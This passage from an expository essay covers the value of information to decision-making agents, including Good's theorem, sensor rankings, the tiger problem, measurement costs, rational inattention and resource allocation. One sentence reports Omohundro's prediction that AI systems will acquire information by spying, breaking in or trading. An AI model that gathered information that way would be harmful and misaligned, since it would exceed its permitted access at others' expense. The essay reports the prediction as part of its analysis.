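where P(*s*) is the agent's probability for state *s* and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of action *a* in that state. This is the probability of the observation multiplied by the action's expected utility after it. An agent that chooses without looking can get the largest row total, maxₐ Σₒ *f*(*a*, *o*). An agent that looks first can get the largest entry in each column, and its expected utility is Σₒ maxₐ *f*(*a*, *o*). Now let *a*\* be the action with the largest row total. In every column the largest entry is at least as large as the entry for *a*\*, so the sum of the largest entries is at least the row total for *a*\*. That completes the proof. The two sides are equal only if *a*\* remains a best action after every observation that has a positive probability.

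Good had several predecessors. Leonard Savage proved the result in 1954, and Brian Skyrms found a proof in the unpublished notes of Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930. Torsell points to a 1931 paper by the Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson, who made a closely related argument about someone choosing a series of bets.

The theorem concerns averages, so a particular observation can still leave the agent worse off. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) gives the example of someone who thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so the person plans to stay in. If they learn, correctly, that it is not raining, they expect 10 from going out, so they go. If it is windy, they get 6, but they would have got 8 by staying in without asking about the rain. Before they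 ask, though, they can expect (2/3) × 10 + (1/3) × 8 = 9.33 if they ask and 8 if they don't.

Pettigrew also shows that the result still holds when the agent does not know which decision it will face, if it assigns probabilities to the possible decisions and also updates on which one it faces once it learns this.

### Ranking sensors without knowing the goal

Good's theorem compares having a sensor with having none, whereas the statistician David Blackwell compared different sensors in 1951. One sensor is a *garbling* of another if you can reproduce its signals by adding random noise to the other's signals, where the noise does not depend on the state. For example, a forecast that is right 80% of the time is a garbling of one that is right 90% of the time, because randomly reversing the better forecast one time in eight gives 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8.

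Blackwell proved that one sensor is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem exactly when the other is a garbling of it, meaning that adding noise to the first sensor's output can reproduce the second's. The first sensor is at least as valuable in that case because an agent that has it can add the noise itself and then act as it would have with the second. The converse is harder to prove. It implies that if neither sensor is a garbling of the other, each is worth more than the other for some actions and utilities.

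Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* explains the ordering by the plans that each sensor makes possible. A more informative sensor allows every plan that a less informative one does, and adds others. A walker with the 90% forecast can take the umbrella on 90% of rainy days and only 10% of dry ones, which is impossible with the 80% forecast. The same walker can also match anything the 80% forecast allows, by sometimes acting against the 90% forecast.

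Pettigrew similarly compares looking before choosing to adding a new option, which is worth nothing if an existing option is just as good. For example, a walker whose weightless umbrella opened by itself in the rain would have no use for a forecast.

Blackwell's ordering does not rank many pairs of sensors, such as the following two rain alarms. The oversensitive one sounds before all rain and also on half of dry days. The undersensitive one never sounds on a dry day but misses half of the rainy ones. If the oversensitive alarm is silent, the day is certain to be dry, and if the undersensitive alarm sounds, it is certain to rain. Adding noise to one alarm's signal cannot reproduce the other's, because each gives a certainty that the other cannot. Which alarm is worth more depends on the walker's utilities, and the ranking reverses between the two sets of numbers from the original umbrella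 example.

| Utility of dry and free; dry but encumbered; wet | Choice without an alarm | Value of oversensitive alarm | Value of undersensitive alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10; 5; 0 | take the umbrella | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 8; 4; 2 | leave it | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A walker who would normally take an umbrella gains most from proof that the day will be dry, while one who would normally leave it at home gains most from proof of rain. They would therefore buy different alarms, even though they have the same beliefs and rank the outcomes in the same order.

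The ordering also depends on what the information is about. Ye points out that the 90% forecast is more informative about the weather than the 80% forecast, but less informative about what the 80% forecaster will predict. So knowing that an agent generally likes information is not enough to predict which sensors it will want.

### Reading value from a diagram

Sometimes the structure of a decision shows that an observation is worthless, whatever the probabilities and utilities. An *influence diagram* represents a decision as a network whose nodes are chance events, decisions and utilities. Its arrows show which nodes directly affect which others, and an arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees the variable before it chooses. In the walker's diagram, arrows run from the weather to the forecast, from the forecast to the decision, and from both the weather and the decision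 to the utility.

In a diagram with one decision, the modeller tests an observation in two steps. The modeller first finds the utilities that the decision can affect, then checks whether the observation could still carry information about them once the agent's choice and all its other observations are fixed. A rule called d-separation makes it possible to check this from the arrows alone. If the observation could carry no further information, its arrow is *nonrequisite* and the modeller can delete it. The forecast passes the test when the walker has no other observations. If the walker can see the weather directly, the forecast fails, because it is related to the walker's utility only through the weather.

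Tom Everitt and colleagues, who were studying the incentives of AI systems, showed in 2021 that this test is complete for a single decision, meaning that whenever an observation passes, some combination of probabilities and utilities gives it positive value. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) uses diagrams to rank variables by the value of knowing them perfectly, also without numerical calculation.

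When a model contains several decisions, deleting one arrow can make another useless. Suppose an assistant reads the forecast and sends a message to a walker who can already see the weather. The walker doesn't need the message, so the modeller deletes the arrow from the message to the walker. The forecast had seemed to matter to the assistant only because the message could influence the walker. The assistant's decision now affects nothing of value, so the modeller can also delete the arrow from the forecast to the assistant.

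Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed this repeated deletion in 2000 and proved that it never removes a useful observation. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) proves the converse for diagrams whose decisions an agent can solve one at a time, working backwards. In these diagrams, if an arrow remains after all the deletions, the observation it represents is valuable for some choice of probabilities and utilities.

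The result does not cover an agent's memory of its own past decisions. Such a memory can pass the test and still be worthless, because an agent that always makes the same optimal first decision does not need to look up what it did.

### Pricing the tiger problem

Passing the graphical test shows only that an observation could be valuable for some probabilities and rewards. The sensor in the tiger problem passes, yet a single reading from it can be worth nothing even when those numbers are quite ordinary.

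In a single-round version with no discounting, the agent may also walk away for a payoff of 0. The payoffs are still 10 for the safe door, −100 for the tiger, and −1 for each reading, which is 85% accurate. Opening a door before taking any readings has an expected value of −45, so walking away is better. Perfect knowledge would be worth 10.

Opening a door is better than walking away only when the agent is more than 10/11, or about 91%, sure of where the tiger is. One reading makes it 85% sure. Opening the door would then be worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent would still walk away. The reading therefore adds nothing to the agent's expected reward, and taking it subtracts 1.

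Two readings are both right with probability 0.7225 and both wrong with probability 0.0225, so when they agree the agent is about 97% sure. If it opens a door when they agree and walks away when they do not, its expected payoff is 7.225 − 2.25 = 4.975. Two readings that are each worthless alone are therefore worth almost half as much as perfect knowledge when combined. The table continues the calculation for an agent that must decide in advance how many readings to take.

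| Readings bought together | Value before cost | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 4.975 | 2.975 |
| 3 | 5.80 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 7.71 | 3.71 |
| 5 | 8.13 | 3.13 |

An agent that can decide after each reading whether to take another does better still, because it can stop early when the readings agree and continue when they conflict. Its best rule is to listen until it has heard the tiger three more times on one side than on the other. It then opens the correct door with probability 0.9945, which is worth 9.40 on average. This takes about 4.24 readings on average, so the net value is about 5.16.

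At a lead of three, no further reading can improve the agent's expected result, because opening the door is already worth 9.40 and even a perfect reading could raise this only to 10, while taking it subtracts 1. At a lead of two, opening the door is worth 6.68, while continuing until the lead reaches three is worth 7.84. Always stopping at a lead of two would give the agent a net value of 3.99, and always waiting for a lead of four would give it 4.19.

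In the repeated version that Kaelbling and colleagues analysed, the agent does best by stopping at a lead of two, because each extra reading also delays the next reward. If the payoffs above repeat indefinitely, the agent earns about 1.08 per step by stopping at two and about 0.98 by stopping at three.

An agent that bought a reading only if that reading alone justified its price would never start listening, and would earn 0 when 5.16 was available. Listening is worthwhile at any price up to about 2.49 per reading, even though the first reading is worth nothing by itself. Valuing a sensor one reading at a time can therefore greatly underestimate its worth. The error is largest when the penalty for a mistake is so large that the agent needs several pieces of evidence before it will act.

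### Rivals who react

Good's theorem implies that even a worthless reading does no harm if it is free. Free information can have negative value only if one of the theorem's premises fails, such as the premise that the observation changes only what the agent knows.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that public information can destroy people's chance to insure one another. Suppose two farmers own neighbouring fields. One field will flood, with each equally likely to be the one, and the other will yield 100 sacks of grain. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks they end up with. If they agree beforehand to share the harvest, each gets 50 sacks and a utility of 7.07. If a public forecast reveals which field will flood before they have agreed, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Each farmer then faces an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, for an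 average of 5, so the forecast lowers both farmers' expected utility by 2.07 even though it is free.

A defender of Good's theorem can reply that this forecast is not free information, because it changes what the neighbour will agree to. A farmer who saw it in secret, without the neighbour suspecting, could agree to share only when their own field was not safe, which would raise their expected utility to 8.54. The reply is correct, but it leaves the practical question of whether an agent can look without others knowing.

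### Imprecise probabilities

The proof also assumes that the agent has one probability for each state. In 2008 Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld examined agents that have a set of probabilities instead, and found that such agents may prefer not to receive information.

To show how this happens, Pettigrew uses an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. An agent can bet that the next ball will be yellow or black, which wins with a probability of exactly 2/3, or that it will be yellow or red, which wins with a probability of between 1/3 and 1. An agent that chooses by the worst case, as infra-Bayesian agents do, prefers the first bet. People usually did too when Ellsberg offered them the choice.

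Suppose the agent can first find out whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it is not, the agent chooses red, whose probability is at least 1/3, over black, whose probability could be as low as 0. An agent that looks therefore ends up with the bet on yellow or red, which it ranked lower at the start. By its initial standard, looking cuts its guaranteed chance of winning from 2/3 to 1/3, so it would pay to avoid the information.

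An observation can even make a probability vaguer whatever the agent learns from it. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and an unrelated statement has an unknown probability anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent learns that the coin shows heads if and only if the statement is true. Its probability for heads was exactly 0.5, and now it could be anything from 0 to 1. The same would happen if it learned that the coin shows heads if and only if the statement is false. Statisticians call this *dilation*. An agent that had been willing to take a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 8 on tails would now refuse it in either case. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that agents with sets of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to what they want to predict.

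One response is to change the decision rule. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, favour rules under which an agent with imprecise beliefs may turn down free evidence but never has to. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, separates valuing evidence from Good's inequality and shows that rational agents with imprecise beliefs still defer to their better-informed selves. Neither response restores the theorem for an agent that reapplies the worst-case rule after every observation.

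### Extra weight on bad outcomes

An agent can have exact probabilities and still not maximise expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory in which a rational agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes. To value a gamble, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that much. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an improvement with a probability of one half counts for only a quarter of its size.

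Buchak argued in 2010 that such agents can rationally refuse free evidence. Ye gives an example with two lotteries and *r*(*p*) = *p*².

| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The agent initially values Lottery 1 at (1/2)² + (1/6)² = 0.28 and Lottery 2 at −1 + (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)² = 0.14, so it prefers Lottery 1. Before choosing, it can find out whether state 3 holds. If state 3 holds, both lotteries pay 0. If not, Lottery 1 is worth 1.11 and Lottery 2 is worth 1.22, so the agent switches to Lottery 2. Looking first therefore leads to the same payoffs as choosing Lottery 2 at the start, which the agent initially considers worse than choosing Lottery 1. An expected-utility maximiser would choose Lottery 2 from the start and would be indifferent to looking.

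The agent's preferences violate Savage's *sure-thing principle*, under which an agent should prefer an option now if it would prefer that option both on learning that an event had happened and on learning that it had not. According to Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, Peter Wakker proved in 1988 that any theory permitting violations of the principle will sometimes favour avoiding free evidence, provided agents choose afresh at each stage. Some philosophers consider this a serious objection to such theories, while others give up the idea that free evidence is always worth having.

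Buchak's own explanation is that evidence always carries some risk of misleading the agent. Under expected utility, the likely benefits outweigh that risk, but an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may find the risk too great. Buchak suggested that even when avoiding evidence is a rational way to get what one wants, it might be an irrational way to form beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow disagree, arguing that if the extra weight is rational at all, it should also apply to the risk of ending up with less accurate beliefs. They show that avoiding evidence may then be the better choice even for an agent that cares only about accuracy.

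Another reply keeps the unusual preferences and changes how the agent acts on them. A *resolute* agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out even if it later comes to prefer something else. In the example, it would look, learn that state 3 did not hold, and choose Lottery 1 anyway. Ye proves that for a resolute agent a more informative sensor is never worse, because it only adds plans. Resolute choice also works for the urn, where the agent would stay with yellow or black. Campbell-Moore and Salow agree that it saves the principle but call this somewhat trivial. The agent avoids harm from the evidence by not acting on the preferences it has after seeing it, and a critic may fairly ask why it should follow a plan it no longer prefers.

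### Predictors who respond to a policy

In Good's proof, the utility of an action depends only on the action and the state, not on what the agent would have done in another state. Vladimir Nesov's 2009 thought experiment, *counterfactual mugging*, removes this premise.

A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. An agent that cares only about money and must decide before the toss will agree to pay, since this gives it an average of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. If the agent instead sees the coin first and then does whatever is best from that point on, it will refuse to pay after tails. The predictor foresees this and pays nothing after heads, so seeing the coin before deciding costs the agent $4,950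 on average.

*Updateless* decision theories handle the case by having the agent choose a whole policy from its initial beliefs and then follow it. Such an agent pays after tails, and seeing the coin does it no harm. This is again a form of resolute choice and invites a similar objection: after tails, the agent hands over $100 for the sake of a payment it now knows it will never receive. Even a perfectly resolute agent would still do better without a sensor if a predictor rewarded agents for not having one.

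The premise also matters to theories in which the choice of an action can alter the probabilities of states. One of these, evidential decision theory, judges an action by the probabilities the agent would have on learning that it had chosen that action, whether or not the action causes anything. Skyrms showed that Good's theorem fails for this theory. Pettigrew reports a more general 2024 result by Michael Nielsen that, among theories of this broad family, the theorem holds only for a particular form of causal decision theory, which judges actions by their effects.

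### A later self that the agent distrusts

Good assumed that the agent will update its beliefs correctly after the observation and then choose according to the utilities it has now. An agent that doubts either assumption may have good reason to avoid information.

Ye illustrates the problem with a clock that has no numbers, adapted from an example by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Its single hand points in one of four directions, 1 to 4, which the agent thinks equally likely. By looking, the agent can rule out only the position opposite the hand. It may bet on even or odd, winning $0.40 if right and losing $0.60 if wrong, or decline to bet. Without looking, it declines. If the hand is at 2 and the agent looks, it learns that the position is 1, 2 or 3. It becomes two-thirds confident that the position is odd, bets on odd and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so looking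 guarantees a loss of $0.60.

An agent that used the POMDP belief update with a correct model of its sensor would not make this mistake. It would update on having received the signal "1, 2 or 3", which occurs only when the hand is at 2, so it would know the hand's exact position. Pettigrew attributes the general form of this solution to Miriam Schoenfield, who recommends updating on having received the evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can always do this, because an agent that cannot tell exactly what evidence it has may be unable to update on having received it.

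Testimony can raise the same difficulty. In another of Pettigrew's examples, an investigator suspects a company's chief executive, finance chief and operations chief of fraud, all equally. The chief executive's assistant knows who did it. The assistant will name the culprit if it is the finance chief or the operations chief, but will say it was one of those two if the chief executive is guilty. The investigator will believe whatever the assistant says. Asking still helps if the investigator's choice makes no difference when the chief executive is guilty, because the assistant identifies the culprit in the other cases. Asking does harm if the choice is whether to take a bet that pays 1 when the chief executive is innocent and loses 3 otherwise. The investigator would decline this bet without asking, but always accepts it after asking and loses 1/3 on average.

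In 2021, Kevin Dorst and colleagues identified exactly how much an agent must trust its later self for free information to be safe. Their condition, Total Trust, requires that if the agent learned only that its later self would expect some quantity to be at least *t*, it would also expect the quantity to be at least *t*. This must hold for every quantity and every *t*. They proved that Total Trust holds exactly when the agent would be at least as willing to leave any decision to its later self as to make it now. The clock example violates Total Trust because an agent that learned that its later self would expect a profit from betting on odd would infer that the hand was at an even number.

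The option to listen can have negative value in the tiger problem too. Suppose the agent knows today that its hearing has fallen from 85% to 65% accuracy, but also knows that once it starts listening it will update as if the figure were still 85%. It will listen until one side leads by three readings and then open a door. It will choose correctly only about 86% of the time and will need about 7.3 readings, for an average loss of 12.15. The agent should therefore walk away without listening, even though its later self would expect a gain of 5.16 from the same plan.

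## Sensors that cost resources

The agent in the tiger problem loses 1 unit of reward for each reading. Real agents use up energy, money or time that they could have spent on something else. The way information uses up resources affects how much of it an agent gathers and how much the agent takes from its surroundings to get it. It also matters whether the agent acquires a single reading, a sensor that can produce many readings, or a map.

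### Readings, sensors and maps

An agent must spend resources on each new reading, just as it must use more fuel to do more work. Unlike a unit of fuel, which always does the same amount of work, a reading has a value that depends on what else the agent knows. A second perfect reading of a fact that has not changed has no value. In the tiger problem, the first reading has no value until the agent takes a second.

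Using a sensor does not exhaust it, so its worth grows with the number of decisions it can inform. If a reading of soil moisture costs 5, a farmer who needs more than twenty readings would do better to buy a probe for 100. Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024), in *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, study how a designer should choose an agent's sensors on a fixed budget. In the version that *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) sets out, the designer may use only a limited number of distinct observations and must decide which states will produce which observation, so as to keep the agent's expected cost below a threshold. Konsta and colleagues prove that no algorithm can tell in every case whether this is possible, but there is an algorithm for agents that choose each action from their current observation alone.

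An agent can use a map and share it without losing any of it. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents* (Dolgorukov, Galimullin and Gladyshev, 2024) gives the example of three countries that want to know the same fact about the universe. Building a telescope would cost them 30, 20 and 30 units respectively, but their budgets are 15, 10 and 5. The first two can pay 10 each to build it in the second country, and both learn the whole answer. If they had bought fuel together instead, each would have got only half of it. The third country cannot afford 6.67, an equal three-way share of the telescope, so it learns only that the other two now know the answer.

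Maps can also lose value over time, as batteries can lose charge, but maps do so because the world changes. Suppose an agent records whether a switch is on, and each day there is a 5% chance that someone flips it. After ten days, the probability that the record is right is only 0.67, even if the agent has stored it perfectly.

### A fee for each measurement

The simplest way to model the resources a sensor uses is to make measurement an action and subtract a fixed amount from the agent's reward each time it measures. Panizon (2026) solves a case of this kind exactly in *Optimal Control of a Mesoscopic Information Engine*. A laser trap holds a microscopic particle that jitters in a fluid, and an agent has to move the trap to a target using as little energy as possible. If the agent knows where the particle is, it can use the particle's random motion to recover some energy, but each measurement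 also uses energy.

Just after a measurement, the agent knows the particle's position. Its uncertainty then grows quickly at first and later levels off. The best policy is to wait until the uncertainty passes a threshold and then measure again. Because the uncertainty levels off, a measurement can recover only a limited amount of energy. Panizon calculates the limit as ½*kT*, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If the fee is higher than this, the agent should never measure. When the deadline is far away, Panizon's formula implies that the agent should measure every 0.27 relaxation times if the fee is 10% of the limit, every 0.84 if it is 50%, and every 1.94 if it is 90%. A relaxation time is roughly how long the particle takes to settle in the trap. Close to the deadline, the agent stops measuring whatever the fee, because it has too little time left to use what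 it would learn.

*To Measure or Not* (Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis, 2025) tested measurement fees in a more complicated setting, a simulation of winter wheat in the Netherlands. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Each week for 47 weeks, the agent chose how much nitrogen fertiliser to apply, up to a yearly total of 200 kg per hectare, and which of six quantities to measure. It always saw the weather and the crop's stage of development. The reward was counted in kilograms of wheat per hectare, with deductions for fertiliser, for each trip to spread it and for each measurement.

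In the realistic price list, leaf area and soil moisture cost 5 per reading, soil nitrogen and the crop's nitrogen uptake cost 20, and biomass cost 25. The sixth quantity, a random number unrelated to the crop, cost 10. Baja and colleagues trained agents under four sets of prices and tested them on years not used in training.

| Price per reading | Leaf area, readings per year | Biomass, readings per year | Random number, readings per year | Median yield (tonnes per hectare) |
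|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 23.9 | 24.2 | 23.5 | 7.86 |
| 10 for everything | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 7.59 |
| Realistic, 5 to 25 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7.46 |
| 60 for everything | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.63 |

When readings were free, the agent had no reason to be selective and measured the random number about as often as everything else. Under realistic prices, it almost stopped measuring the random number and relied on the two cheapest measurements. Its readings cost about 77 kg of wheat per hectare each year.

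The drop to 6.63 tonnes overstates the value of the missing information. Baja and colleagues also tested a fixed schedule of three equal doses of fertiliser, which yielded 7.30 tonnes without any measurements. An agent that could not afford to measure could have followed this schedule, so its lower yield is partly a failure of learning. The agent with realistic prices yielded 160 kg more than the schedule and paid 77 kg in fees. This gain is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the schedule's median yield lies entirely within the agent's.

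Training can also teach an agent when to stop measuring. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a language model that could pay to inspect up to 14 options before choosing one. Before training, the model inspected all 14, paid 134 and ended with a net value of −40.71. After reinforcement learning, it stopped after eight inspections, paid 27 and ended with 66.29. Both versions chose the same option, worth 93.29. Stopping early risked missing a better option among the remaining six, but inspecting those would have cost about 18 each. These two runs were chosen as an illustration, so they do not show how often the training helps.

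### Measurements with side effects

Some measurements change the thing the agent is measuring. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies a health app that suggests walks and can survey users about how committed they are to being active. Too many surveys make users less engaged, which makes the app's suggestions less effective.

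Gao and colleagues split the advantage of measuring into two parts. The first is the benefit of choosing the next action with full knowledge of the user's commitment. This benefit is never negative, for the same reason as in Good's theorem. The second is the survey's effect on what happens later, which can be negative enough to outweigh the first.

They tested this in simulations based on data from 42 participants. When surveys did no harm, surveying every day worked best. When surveys did some harm and the user's commitment hardly affected whether a suggestion would work, never surveying was best. In some cases where commitment mattered more, an agent that learned when to survey did best. Never surveying did much worse if the app could not estimate commitment from the user's unprompted activity. The value of surveys therefore depended on what other sources of information the agent had.

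An agent may also fail to gather useful information because of how it plans. One planning shortcut, called QMDP, values each action as if the agent would see the full state from the next step onwards. If the agent in the tiger problem could also wait without penalty, QMDP would make it wait forever, because it would always expect to see where the tiger is at the next step, even without listening. Tan and Xu (2026), in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, prove that the shortcut's error shrinks geometrically with the number of steps the agent plans using its beliefs before applying the shortcut.

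### Paying by the bit

A fee can depend on how much a measurement reveals. In *MaD Physics* (2026), a test of how AI agents investigate simulated physical systems, more precise measurements use more of a single budget, so the agent has to choose between a few precise readings and many rough ones. Panizon also considers a sensor with adjustable precision (the reciprocal of the variance), with a fee proportional to the precision gained. At any given time before the deadline, the agent measures until its uncertainty falls to a level that doesn't depend on how uncertain it was beforehand.

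Economists have a more general theory of this kind, called *rational inattention*, which Christopher Sims introduced in papers of 1998 and 2003. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, apply it to an agent choosing from a list of actions. The agent can design any sensor it likes before it chooses, and pays a fee proportional to the mutual information between the sensor's signal and the state:

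fee = λ × (*H*(prior belief) − average *H*(belief after the signal))

Here λ is the price per unit of information, and *H* is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ *P* log *P*, summed over the states. The unit is the bit if the logarithms are base 2, and the *nat*, about 1.44 bits, if they are natural. An agent that thinks two states equally likely has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. Matějka and McKay justify the formula by imagining that the agent learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed price each, which makes the fee proportional to the expected number of questions.

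They prove that the agent's best policy chooses action *i* with probability

*p*ᵢ exp(*v*ᵢ/λ) ÷ Σⱼ *p*ⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ/λ)

where *v*ᵢ is the payoff of action *i* in the actual state and *p*ᵢ is the overall probability that the agent chooses *i*, averaged over all states. The agent still makes mistakes, but it makes costly ones less often than cheap ones.

Suppose there are two equally likely states, the right action yields 1, the wrong one yields 0, and information costs 0.5 per nat. By symmetry *p* is one half for both actions, so the agent chooses correctly with probability e² ÷ (e² + 1), or 0.88. This requires 0.33 nats (0.47 bits) of information, which cost 0.16. The agent expects 0.72 after this cost, compared with 0.5 if it chooses without information. Learning the state for certain would cost 0.35 and leave 0.65.

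The agent stops at 88% accuracy because each further gain costs more than the last. At accuracy *q*, a small improvement costs λ ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) per unit of accuracy. This cost is zero at 50%, so the agent always acquires some information in this example, and the cost rises without limit as *q* approaches 100%. The agent stops where this cost equals 1, the benefit of being right. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) states more generally that when information has a positive cost, an agent may leave some uncertainty unresolved because removing it would cost more than it was worth.

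An agent that favours one action from the start may gather no information. The walker with the umbrella gives rain a probability of 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and the right choice is worth 5 more than the wrong one whether or not it rains. The formula implies that if the walker gathers any information, it will gather enough to reach odds of exp(5/λ) to 1 for or against rain, whatever the initial odds. When λ is above about 12.3 per nat, exp(5/λ) is below 1.5. The walker is then already more certain of rain than the information would make it, so it takes the umbrella without finding out more.

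The agent never spends resources on telling apart two signals that would lead it to the same action. Matějka and McKay give the example of a traveller who knows how long the train takes but not whether each of two buses, one red and one blue, is fast or slow. If the two buses always run at the same speed, the traveller ignores one of them. If exactly one bus is fast and the train's speed is between those of the two buses, the traveller ignores the train and only tries to find out which bus is fast. If the train is at least as good as a fast bus, the traveller has no reason to learn about either bus.

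Doubling all the payoffs has the same effect on the agent's choices as halving the price of information, so the agent gathers more information when more is at stake. In Sims's 2003 version, the agent has a fixed capacity for information instead of a price, and cannot increase it for important decisions.

Matějka and McKay say that their results depend crucially on this cost function, which fits attention better than it fits most instruments. A forecast that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits for someone who thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, but 0.21 bits for someone who is already 90% sure of rain. Under this cost function, the second person would pay less than half as much for the same forecast, but weather services don't set their prices this way. On the wheat farm, biomass cost five times as much to measure as leaf area because of the labour involved, regardless of the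 number of bits.

### Dividing one budget

An agent that uses energy to gather information also needs energy to act and to compute. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, uses the example of two programs that share a fixed amount of memory to derive a rule for dividing a resource. Each program runs faster with more memory, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. The total running time is lowest when an extra unit would save each program the same amount of time. Otherwise, the agent could reduce the total by moving memory to the program that would save more time with it.

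Omohundro extends this to any resource that a system divides among its parts. When the resource is divided in the best way, an extra unit adds the same amount to expected utility whichever part receives it. He calls this the "resource balance principle". *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) applies the principle to sense organs, computation and memory, among other things. It also predicts that AI systems will try to get information by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors.

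Suppose a mining robot has 12 units of energy to divide among surveying, analysing the survey and digging. The ore it gets, in tonnes, is the energy spent on digging multiplied by the square root of the energy spent on surveying and the square root of the energy spent on analysis. The best division is 3 units for surveying, 3 for analysis and 6 for digging, which yields 18 tonnes. From there, a small amount of extra energy would add ore at a rate of 3 tonnes per unit, whichever activity the robot used it for. Moving one unit from digging to surveying would reduce the yield to 17.3 tonnes, and a robot that spent all its energy on digging would get no ore.

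The rule can mislead an agent when returns do not diminish from the start, as with the readings in the single-round tiger problem. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, in a broader class of problems, the first small amount of information can be worth nothing.

*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) argues that this depends on how one measures the amount of information. If the agent gets the most useful information of a given amount, returns diminish from the start and even a little information has value. If it gets the least useful, the first small amount is almost always worthless. In the tiger problem, one reading from the 85% sensor carries 0.39 bits and is worth nothing by itself. A sensor that revealed the tiger's position 10% of the time and otherwise gave no information would carry 0.1 bits but be worth 1, because the agent could collect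 the reward of 10 whenever it learned the position and walk away when it didn't. Omohundro's rule is therefore safer for an agent that can design its own sensors than for one that has to use whatever sensor it has.

### Hidden bits in the Bit Universe

The model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares counts technology as a resource, so it could include sensors, but its agent has no use for them. To make sensors useful, a modeller has to hide part of the state and let the agent assign probabilities to what it can't see. The modeller also has to replace the agent's fixed list of actions, which can't respond to a reading, with a policy that can. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility, and it must have the resources for each action in every history that could occur, not just on average.

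The following Bit Universe example, which is not a published result, illustrates the difference this makes. Region *g* has 8 bits, and the agent wants as many of them as possible to end up as 1s. Region *h* has 20 bits, and the agent doesn't care what happens to them. As before, burning a bit yields one unit of energy and flipping a bit uses one. The agent starts with no energy. Each bit in *g* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others, and the agent can see it only by using one unit of energy to read it.

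An omniscient agent sees which bits in *g* are 0s and burns one bit of *h* to flip each of them, which takes 4 bits of *h* on average. A blind agent, which has no sensor, gains nothing by flipping a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it has no reason to burn anything. An agent with a sensor reads all 8 bits and then flips the 0s, which takes 8 + 4 = 12 units of energy on average.

If each hidden bit instead has a 90% chance of being 0, the blind agent does best by flipping all 8. The table gives the smallest number of bits each agent must burn, on average, to get its highest expected utility.

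| Chance that a hidden bit is 0 | Agent | Bits burned | Expected number of 1s in *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | omniscient | 4 | 8 |
| 50% | blind | 0 | 4 |
| 50% | sensing | 12 | 8 |
| 90% | omniscient | 7.2 | 8 |
| 90% | blind | 8 | 7.2 |
| 90% | sensing | 15.2 | 8 |

The sensing agent burns more energy than the omniscient agent in both cases, because it uses energy to sense as well as to act. The blind agent burns less than the omniscient agent in the first case and more in the second, where it wastes some energy turning 1s into 0s. Ignorance can therefore make an agent take more or less than the original model predicts, depending on its prior and its sensors.

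The sensing agent uses this much energy only because it has plenty. Suppose *h* has just 8 bits and each hidden bit has a 90% chance of being 0. Flipping a bit without reading it uses one unit of energy and adds 0.8 to the expected number of 1s. Reading the bit first and flipping it only if it is 0 adds 0.9, but uses 1.9 units on average. The agent therefore does best to use all its energy flipping bits without reading them.

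The result also depends on how the agent burns bits for information. If it could burn 5 bits once for a lasting sensor and then take readings without burning more, it would burn an average of 9 bits in the 50% case instead of 12. Such a sensor can almost eliminate a large difference between this agent and the omniscient one. With 800 hidden bits and enough bits to burn, the agent would burn 405 on average with the sensor and 1,200 if it burned a bit for each reading, while the omniscient agent would burn 400. If the agent instead burned one bit for each bit of mutual information, it would still burn 12 on average in the 50% case. In the 90% case, the 8 hidden bits hold only 3.75 bits of uncertainty, so it would burn about 11 bits instead of 15.2.

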